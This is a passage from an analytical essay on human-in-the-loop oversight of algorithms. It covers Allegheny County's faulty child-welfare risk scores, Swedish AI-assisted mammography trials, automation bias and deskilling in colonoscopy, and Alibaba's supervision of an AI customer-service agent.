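A longer manuscript by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, shows how common the errors were. In a slightly different sample of 10,946 calls, the displayed score matched the corrected one in only 2,458, or 22%. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Most errors were small, but 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have carried a flag did not, and 41 calls carried one by mistake.

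Among calls that displayed a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others, so they were not simply following the screen. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because the agency went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases with too low a score, against 15% of the other investigated cases. Calls that should have carried a flag led to an investigation about equally often whatever the screen displayed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

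Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Below the top range, they investigated these calls about as often as calls with the same score displayed correctly. They followed 66% of all displayed flags and 57% of the mistaken ones, but there were only about 41 mistaken flags, so the difference could easily be chance. Fogliato and colleagues also found signs that calls with a mistaken flag were more likely to be investigated than similar calls without a flag, and that these investigations led to services less often. This hints at automation bias in the one situation where staff had to do extra work to disagree with the software.

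### Catching an error without knowing about it

The screeners could make up for the fault because it did not affect their own information. They had heard the caller, and they could open the database and see the three earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero. A screener in that position can recommend an investigation without knowing that the 12 on her screen should be an 18, as long as she has the authority to do so. Michigan's staff worked from the software's own decision trees, so they had much less independent information to check it against.

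Many of the Allegheny screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of screening at a child abuse hotline, reports that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. That would help when the scores are right, but it could make newer staff more likely to be misled by a fault like Allegheny's.

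A less flattering possible explanation for the results is that screeners ignored the score completely. They would still have investigated families with long records more often than families without them, and so would have appeared to be correcting the tool.

Staff probably didn't ignore the tool completely. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but the kinds of calls they investigated changed. Among calls with a corrected foster-care score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, even though most of those calls had no flag on the screen. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the displayed scores were often still fairly high, and that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

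*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. If Allegheny's screeners behaved similarly, they withstood the wrong scores partly because the tool had limited influence on them. A tool that staff trusted more might have improved more decisions when it worked normally, but also done more damage when it failed.

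The study is also limited to one county, and it cannot separate the effects of the call, the records, the staff's training and their authority to disagree, since all were present throughout. The fault affected some kinds of family more than others, so calls with wrong scores may have differed from other calls in ways the corrected score doesn't capture.

The researchers also did not measure whether children were safer. The corrected score is only a forecast, and the same agency decides whether to offer services, so neither measures safety. The study has no comparable outcome for the calls that staff screened out. *Better Together?* (Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere, provides better evidence on harm. It reports that giving staff access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injury, possibly because it freed staff to concentrate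 on other details of the allegation. However, the trial used a working tool, so it did not test whether people can catch a faulty one.

### Nobody reported the fault

The county found the fault some time after launch and disclosed it, which De-Arteaga and colleagues praise as unusual. They do not mention any screener reporting the fault. They suggest that staff might have noticed it if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score, although staff might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records.

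Correcting a case and reporting a faulty system are different tasks. The county treated the score as one consideration among several and expected screeners to disagree with it sometimes, so a screener who disagreed had no reason to think anything was broken. Screeners also didn't normally learn what happened to families after the call, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, so they couldn't compare scores with results.

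The screeners also knew little about how the tool worked. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research which found that they considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and that they made a game of working out what drove the scores. People who find a tool's normal behaviour puzzling will struggle to recognise a malfunction.

The fault was much easier to see in the totals than in any single call. Flags appeared on 932 of the 10,946 calls, about 9%, but would have appeared on 26% with the corrected scores. Comparing a monthly count of flags with the number the developers expected would probably have revealed the shortfall. Running a few old cases through the live system and checking the scores by hand might also have exposed the fault.

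A separate error, which lasted only four months, made the tool display newborns' risk scores as 0 until the end of November 2016. It isn't clear who prompted the repair, but a 0 is obviously wrong on a scale that starts at 1, whereas a screener couldn't tell from a score of 12 alone that it should have been 18.

The staff's success may have helped to hide the fault in the tool. If they had followed the low scores, investigations of high-risk families would have fallen sharply, and somebody might have asked why. Instead, staff still had many of those families investigated, and the tool kept producing wrong scores. As with Michigan's appeals, each correction applied to only one case.

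### Race and the value of overrides

About half of the county's reports involve a Black child, although Black people make up 13.5% of its population. Cheng and colleagues examined what would have happened if staff had relied only on the tool's scores and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. That policy would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 percentage points.

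After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The gaps became 17.9 and 7.1 points, so the main result held, but the comparison of accuracy changed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. In the second, the staff were right for 50.4% and the tool for 48.4%. The researchers concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate. Both analyses defined being right as correctly predicting another report or foster care, whereas the staff were also judging whether a child was safe now.

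Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21% of the children whose scores called for a mandatory investigation. That figure overstates how often supervisors deliberately overrode the tool, because the analysis used corrected scores and many of the mandatory-investigation flags never appeared on the screen. Staff gave reasons for discounting the tool, and one worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant.

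Because the county never let the tool decide alone, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff before it was introduced. The racial gap in investigations, which had been 10.9 points, fell by 3.3 points, mostly among the highest-risk calls, where the tool's default was to investigate. A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions improved, since some of the gap may reflect real differences in danger, but missed dangers also became rarer. The share of calls that staff screened out and that were followed by a foster-care placement within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children.

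Two of the paper's three authors built the tool. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied a shorter period, found no significant change in the racial gap. The paper says that the fault affected only a small fraction of calls, which is hard to reconcile with the mismatch in 78% of them, even if most of the errors were small. But its main results do not depend on the displayed scores. Together, the studies suggest that the tool helped staff find some dangerous cases and that staff prevented some of the disparities the tool would have produced alone.

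### Criticism and current use

Families cannot catch wrong scores that staff miss. An Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center site reported that neither parents nor their lawyers are allowed to know the scores. HRDAG (2023), a human rights data analysis group, examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union and objected that some of its predictors keep parents under suspicion permanently. Screeners can discount an old record in one case, but they cannot remove it from the model. The US Department of Justice also became concerned about the tool's effect on parents with disabilities.

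The county has revised the tool several times since 2018, and in October 2026 Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page still described it as supporting screeners' decisions. According to *The Number That Knocks*, in the advocacy newsletter PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), the federal inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026. Separately, a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who say the agency took their child because of their disabilities. All the defendants are individuals, but NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, expects the tool to feature if the case goes to trial.

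## Breast-cancer screening in Sweden with one reader in place of two

Allegheny County had no good way to find out what happened to the children whose cases its staff screened out. Missed cancers are easier to track, because a missed tumour often grows until somebody diagnoses it. Researchers in Sweden could therefore remove one of the two people who check a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and later count the cancers that were missed.

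### Double reading and the cancers it misses

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, the decision on whether to recall the woman for more tests goes to a consensus discussion or a third reader. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes the job as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. This is close to the watching that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. Double reading compensates by having a second radiologist repeat the work, but it doubles the readings required from a specialty that is short of staff.

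The standard way to measure what both readers missed is to count interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They are usually found because a woman has symptoms, so the count doesn't depend on the radiologists' judgment or the software's output. It includes cancers missed at any check in the workflow. Interval cancers also matter to patients because they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

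The measure is imperfect. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20–30% of interval cancers at the earlier screening. A slow-growing tumour that both readers miss may also stay hidden until the next round, and it then isn't counted as an interval cancer. But if researchers randomly assign women to two groups, new and slow-growing tumours should be about equally common in each, so a difference in interval cancers can be put down to the screening.

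### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial took place at four sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

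Under double reading, every image gets a second opinion, so nobody has to decide which ones need it. The MASAI trial gave that decision to software, with a score of 10 as the threshold for a second reading. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial recorded.

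In early results for all the women in the trial, screening with the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). This was encouraging, but it didn't settle whether dropping the second reader was safe, because a programme could find more cancers in total and still miss some dangerous ones that the second reader would have caught.

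The trial's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate, which required two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, so the miss rate is 100% minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

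| | Software plus one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with the software was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the new method passed.

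ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which goes further than the evidence. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. The data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%, which would be about 17 extra interval cancers in a group of this size. There were fewer invasive interval cancers with the software (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but the researchers reported these differences only descriptively.

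The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers than screening in the control group, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared over the following two years. Since the two groups should have started with about the same number of tumours, that leaves 65 extra cancers to explain. Some may be due to chance, but most would probably have stayed hidden for more than two years without the software. Some of those would have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a worse stage, and others might never have caused harm. Without the 65, sensitivity with the software falls from 80.5% to about 77%, much closer to the control group's 73.8%.

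Overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless cancers, leads to unnecessary treatment. MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The kinds of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the additional cancers as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be harmless.

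### What the second reader was worth

The MASAI trial automated the choice of which women got a second reader. A radiologist still read every image, and Gommers said that the results do not support replacing health professionals, because the method requires at least one of them for each examination.

The trial also changed two things at once. In the software group, most women's mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of two, and every radiologist had a tool that pointed out suspicious areas. Removing the second reader may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the tool helped radiologists find more than enough others to make up for them. A third group with two radiologists and the software might have done even better. Because there was no such group, we can't work out the second reader's conditional catch rate from the trial.

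Other studies help to separate the two changes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, includes a study from South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Adding software raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 without a significant change in recalls, so the software seems to help a lone reader.

The review also covers ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm that compared several ways of reading the same women's images. One radiologist plus the software found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The software alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The Radiological Society of North America reports a less favourable result from a simulation on more than 249,000 past mammograms in southern Denmark. Replacing the first reader with software left detection unchanged, but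 replacing the second lowered sensitivity by 1.5%.

The software seems to be a decent substitute for a second reader partly because it catches some of what people miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, whose later outcomes were known. The system flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which by definition the original readers had let through. In practice, a radiologist would still have had to agree to each recall. But the software made different mistakes from the human readers, which is the advantage Anna had over Ben in the invoice office.

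Programmes in Denmark and Germany have also reported finding more cancers with software than without, although neither comparison was randomised. MASAI remains the strongest evidence, but it covers one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) adds that 14 of the trial's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and that the trial lasted a single screening round.

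### Images that nobody reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that went further by testing a strategy in which radiologists left most examinations unread. The trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without software. Under the AI strategy, the software classified examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

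The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, against 198 for the standard strategy. It also raised the share of women recalled from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about 220 more women. That was more than the 5% relative increase the researchers had allowed, so the strategy failed their test for recalls.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by the standard one. In 11 of the 24, the software had scored the examination as low risk, so nobody would have looked at it under the AI strategy. Most of the 11 were subtle, and 9 were in tomosynthesis, a technique that builds a layered image from several X-rays.

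Those 11 cancers are a rare direct measurement of what human readers add after software has cleared an examination. The software cleared 19,917 examinations. Reading them all twice took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer the software had missed. Standard double reading of the higher-scoring examinations took about 120 readings per cancer. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably decide that their time is better used elsewhere.

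All 54 extra cancers were in examinations that radiologists read with the software's help, so they do not offset the 11 that could be missed by leaving images unread. A programme could keep that help and still have one person look at the low-scoring images, much as MASAI did. Leaving those images unread could therefore miss up to 11 cancers in 31,301 women, though the harm would be smaller if the next screening round caught some of them in time.

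The Spanish trial couldn't measure interval cancers because cancers found by only one strategy were still diagnosed, so no group's care depended on the AI strategy alone. The 11 cancers also include only those that two radiologists saw. The count omits any tumours that the software cleared and the radiologists also missed, although more human reading would not have caught those either.

Researchers have tried many other cut-offs. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to integrate the software, found studies in which the software cleared from 20% to 70% of examinations without a reader. In one more cautious Norwegian trial, described in the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*, one radiologist reads the images that the software rates as low or medium risk, and two read those it rates as high risk.

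If nobody reads the images that the software clears, nobody can notice from them that it has started to go wrong. When the NHS researchers installed Google's system at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the team had to reset the threshold for a flag. If the system had been clearing images on its own, the wrong threshold could have caused it to miss cancers for months before they were diagnosed as interval cancers. As with Allegheny's missing flags, such a change is easier to see in totals than in single cases. A clinic that expects the software to clear 64% of examinations could investigate if the figure suddenly rose to 75%.

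Hospitals don't always check a model's overall results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independently evaluated it. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, and researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

### When the software misleads the reader

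Keeping one radiologist protects patients only if the radiologist can still notice what the software missed. Several experiments suggest that this is harder when the software's output is on the screen.

In the best-known experiment, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. Moderately experienced readers did almost as badly as beginners, with their share of correct ratings falling from 81.3% to 24.8%. We can't infer from these figures how many cancers MASAI's readers would overlook. Readers in the experiment assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, and a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer. Their answers also had no effect on any patient's care.

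A smaller experiment is closer to the situation of a lone reader. Ten NHS screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. When the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The additional misses are errors of omission, the less obvious form of automation bias. The sample was very small, and the researchers had deliberately included many of the software's errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

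The drop, if real, is compatible with MASAI's good results. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software marks 90 of the tumours. Of the 10 it misses, an unaided reader would find about 7 and a reader misled by the software about 4, a loss of roughly 3 cancers. If the marks help the reader find 4 more of the other 90 than they would have found unaided, a trial that counts all cancers together will show an improvement, even though the reader catches fewer of the cancers the software misses. The gain would shrink, and could become a loss, if the software began to miss more.

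The form of the advice may matter too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesises that software helps in mammography partly because it marks a spot that the radiologist can quickly inspect, whereas a finished diagnosis takes much more work to verify. This would explain why people might cope better with MASAI's marks than with the ready-made ratings in Dratsch's experiment. It is less reassuring about missed tumours, where there is no mark to inspect.

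Experience seems to offer some protection, though the studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When reading scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the software and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on 30 readings. The experiment tested only false alarms, while the greater danger for a lone mammogram reader is a cancer that the software misses.

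Double reading guards against this because neither radiologist needs to see the other's opinion before forming their own. That independence matters even when the advice comes from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A programme with one reader could keep some of this independence by having the radiologist record a judgment before seeing the AI's marks, but the extra time would reduce the savings.

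### Whether readers keep their skill

A radiologist who reads with software for years may also become worse at reading without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that highlights possible growths on the screen helps doctors find more adenomas. In a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with such software and in 36.7% without it.

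Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the study that raised concern about doctors losing skill, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced AI software in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

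The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods, and that it is unclear whether chance alone determined who had an unaided examination after the software arrived. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. However, one known difference between the periods should have raised the detection rate, since the second period included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, so the decline may have been mostly in less dangerous growths.

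A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients this was no better than their original rate.

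This is reassuring, but it doesn't disprove the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, where much of any loss might occur, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by then, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients and may have been relying on it out of habit. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study by Okumura and colleagues, also calls that study's findings a reassuring signal. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible but unproven risk, and nobody has shown that it carries over to mammography.

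Loss of skill from relying on software could affect how we interpret trials like MASAI. Budzyń and colleagues asked whether software's advantage in earlier colonoscopy trials came partly from doctors getting worse without it. The same could be true of a screening trial if the same radiologists read for both groups, since any loss of skill would make the control group's results look worse. But regular practice at reading without software for the control group might also have helped them keep their skill. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method. A region that uses it for everyone has no control group, so its radiologists will get that practice only if someone sets aside images for them to read unaided.

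## Customer-service supervisors and a monitoring algorithm at Alibaba

A customer-service chat can get worse while it waits, unlike the mammograms that software chose for a second reading in the Swedish trial. A customer is harder to satisfy after six useless replies than after two, so the detection interval may end well before the chat does.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. An AI agent answered customers directly while a worker and two algorithms monitored for problems. Either the worker or the algorithms could trigger a handover to the worker.

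### Two routes to a human

Before Alibaba introduced the AI agent, a simple chatbot sorted customers' questions and passed the ones it couldn't resolve to remote gig workers. The workers handled about three chats at a time, following decision trees for common problems. They wrote every reply themselves, so they were already in the conversation if a customer was getting annoyed.

The AI agent took over the replies in chats about standard problems, which made up about 6% of the total. A worker remained responsible for each of these chats and could watch it on a separate screen. Because workers could not watch everything, Alibaba also ran two monitoring algorithms. One raised a technical flag when it detected a request beyond what the AI agent could do. The other raised an emotional flag when it detected wording that suggested frustration or doubt. Either flag handed the chat to the worker,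 who then had to finish it. The worker could also step in without waiting for a flag.

From 15 to 31 August 2024, Alibaba ran an experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. It randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI agent on eligible chats while handling their other chats as usual. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The researchers measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, and how the customer rated the service from 1 to 5. Only 17% of customers gave a rating.

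Under AI supervision, eligible chats were about 15% shorter but rated 0.41 points lower. Repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points in the daily analysis, which could be chance, and by a statistically significant 2.5 points in the hourly analysis. Wang and colleagues conclude that the system had little effect on whether problems got solved, but a small deterioration seems quite possible.

### What followed each kind of escalation

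To see when the human check worked, the researchers grouped 11,069 supervised chats by how each had escalated. They then matched each chat to a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

| Type of chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical flag | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Emotional flag | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
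| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (significant only at the 10% level) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

(The paper gives the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%. Those are coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of duration, and the table converts them to ordinary percentages.)

Workers took over 65% of the chats, even though Alibaba had selected those chats as suitable for AI. After a technical flag, the worker made up for the AI agent's failure, but the chat took somewhat longer. After an emotional flag, the chat took 50% longer than a normal one, and the customer was still more likely to come back for more help and gave a much worse rating. Chats in which the supervisor stepped in first did better on all three measures than chats with emotional flags.

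Customers rated the chats with no escalation almost as badly as the ones with emotional flags, even though the chats with no escalation include the conversations that went most smoothly. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI agent's style of communication, since these customers came back no more often than usual. That is plausible, but dissatisfied customers can also give up instead of coming back. Wang and colleagues don't estimate how many of these customers needed a person, so the miss rate of the combined human and software check is unknown.

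Multiplying each group's change in rating by its share of chats gives an average fall of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 from the randomised comparison. About two-thirds of this fall comes from chats that never escalated, and less than a fifth from those with emotional flags. Most of the fall would therefore remain even if ratings were fully restored for every customer who triggered an emotional flag.

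### Late handovers and lost effort

Wang and colleagues think that timing explains why emotional flags turned out so badly. Technical flags and supervisors' own interventions tended to come early, when customers were only moderately annoyed, while emotional flags came later. They report timing as a fraction of the whole chat, which can mislead, because a handover looks later if the worker then ends the chat quickly. But their averages imply that customers had very roughly seven exchanges with the AI agent before an emotional flag, compared with three or four in the other escalated chats.

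Workers also seem to have tried less hard after an emotional flag. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical flag and 9.9 when they had stepped in themselves. A language model scored the transcripts and rated workers as proactive (for instance, explaining things without being asked) in 44% of chats with emotional flags and about 57% of the others. Workers also scored lower after emotional flags for seeking information and offering solutions, though not for empathy.

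The proposed explanation is learned helplessness, a psychological term for giving up after learning that one's actions make no difference. Co-author Lauren Lu argues in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. One fewer message in ten is a small difference, and the researchers inferred the workers' state of mind from transcripts. A worker who joins after seven exchanges may have fewer questions left to ask, and an angry customer may leave before the worker can suggest anything. The gap in proactivity is larger and harder to dismiss, but it could still reflect some customers' unwillingness to listen.

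Pay may have contributed too. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay for ordinary chats by a bonus based on quality, but the paper mentions no such bonus for AI-eligible chats, which it describes as paid by volume. If there was none, a worker with two other conversations open had little financial reason to persist with the angriest customer. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because workers did more after technical flags for the same pay. Still, paying people for successful rescues may be a cheaper remedy than a new algorithm.

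### Did stepping in early cause the better results?

Alibaba randomly assigned workers to supervise the AI agent, so the overall drop in ratings for eligible chats is solid evidence. Because it didn't randomly assign the type of escalation, the differences between the table's rows could come from the customers as well as from the timing.

The researchers matched chats on the topic, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and background facts about the customer and worker. They could not match on what happened later in the chat, which emotional flags depend on. Suppose one customer in ten gets angry no matter who replies, and angry customers rate the chat 2 while everyone else rates it 4. Chats with emotional flags would average 2, while the matched chats, with the usual mix of angry and calm customers, would average 3.8. The comparison would show a loss of 1.8 points even though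 neither the AI agent nor the late handover did any harm.

Supervisors also chose which chats to enter. They may have stepped in where they thought they could help and left the customers they thought were beyond help to the algorithm, which would make early intervention look more effective than it was. They may instead have picked the hardest chats, so that their results understate how much they helped.

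They also dealt with a different mix of problems. The company's data don't record why a supervisor took over, but the researchers read the chats and believe the reasons were both technical and emotional. If 56% of these chats had emotional problems and 44% had technical ones, and ratings for each kind changed exactly as they did after a flag, ratings would fall by 0.52 points overall. This matches the fall in the table, so the milder drop in ratings may have nothing to do with supervisors' judgment.

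Repeat contact is better evidence for the supervisors than ratings are. The same mix would have raised repeat contact by about 3.5 points, but it fell by 3.2. The gap in ratings between emotional flags and supervisors' interventions is 0.40 points, with a standard error of about 0.26 if the two estimates are independent, so chance could explain it. Only 446 and 418 chats in the two comparisons had ratings. The gap in repeat contact is 9.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, which is much harder to attribute to chance, though supervisors' choice of cases could still explain it.

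Supervisors started 19% of escalations. We can't calculate from this how much safety they added, because the algorithms might have flagged many of the same chats a few replies later. Finding out would require an experiment that sometimes prevented supervisors from stepping in and tracked what happened to the customers.

The experiment also tested an early system and covered only workers' first 17 days as supervisors. The comparison ended the next day, when Alibaba extended the AI agent to everyone. A more capable agent would presumably frustrate fewer people, but how workers respond when they take over an angry customer may change more slowly.

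### Specialist supervisors or mixed jobs

If supervisors are better at catching trouble early, a company might want some of them to do only that. These specialists would have more time to watch and might step in sooner. However, they could lose touch with the problems customers bring, much as Bainbridge feared for operators who only monitor a plant. They would also spend their days dealing with customers who were already frustrated with a machine. Lu thinks such workers would need extra training, incentives and recognition, according to the Tuck School of Business.

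In the experiment, every supervisor also handled ordinary chats, and those chats improved. Their ratings rose by 0.091 points, and the chats became 1.8% shorter. Workers switched away from them less often, apparently because the AI agent had taken over some of the work. The quality bonus on ordinary chats may also have encouraged workers to direct their spare attention to them.

Ordinary chats were 94% of the total, so their gain of 0.091 affects the average rating more than the loss of 0.412 does. The gain contributes about +0.09 and the loss about −0.02, which fits the overall estimate of +0.055, though that estimate was not statistically significant. The balance depends on the share of chats the AI agent handles. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once that share passed about 18%. This figure is only a rough guide, because the benefit to ordinary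 chats might grow as the agent took on more work.

The experiment had no group of specialist supervisors, so we can only guess at their advantages and drawbacks. Mixed jobs have one measured benefit, which is a reason to prefer them until someone tests specialist supervisors.

### Whether an earlier alarm would close the gap

Wang and colleagues suggest training the monitoring algorithm to detect frustration sooner. Their best evidence is that workers put in about as much effort after a technical flag from the algorithm as when they stepped in themselves. Timing seems to have mattered more than who triggered the handover. If so, software could take over the job of noticing problems early.

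*Time to Transfer* (2020) proposed timing handovers by predicting when a chatbot was about to fail, and argued that a slightly early handover should not count as a complete mistake. In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021), Liu, Song and colleagues, some of whom worked at Alibaba, combined that prediction with an estimate of the customer's satisfaction.

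A more sensitive alarm would also fire more often on customers who are fine. If a new alarm caught 80% of the 954 chats with emotional flags early, and also fired on 20% of the 3,874 chats that never escalated, it would produce 763 useful handovers and 775 needless ones. That might be a serious problem in a hospital or a benefits office, but here a false alarm takes a few minutes of a worker's time, and the customer may well prefer the handover, given how poorly people rated the AI agent even when nothing went wrong. So a low escalation threshold makes sense as long as there are enough workers to take the chats.

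It is less clear that software can detect the early signs. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) examined phone calls in which an AI agent followed up with eye patients. In six calls, they located the first moment when human listeners heard frustration. Two Gemini models reading the transcripts each caught only two of the six moments, both in cases where the patient had stated the complaint, such as "You misunderstand." With the audio, one model caught four and the other three. In a larger set of 30 calls, five models reading transcripts each flagged only 3 or 4 of 39 frustrated one-word replies, and the newest model did no better than the others.

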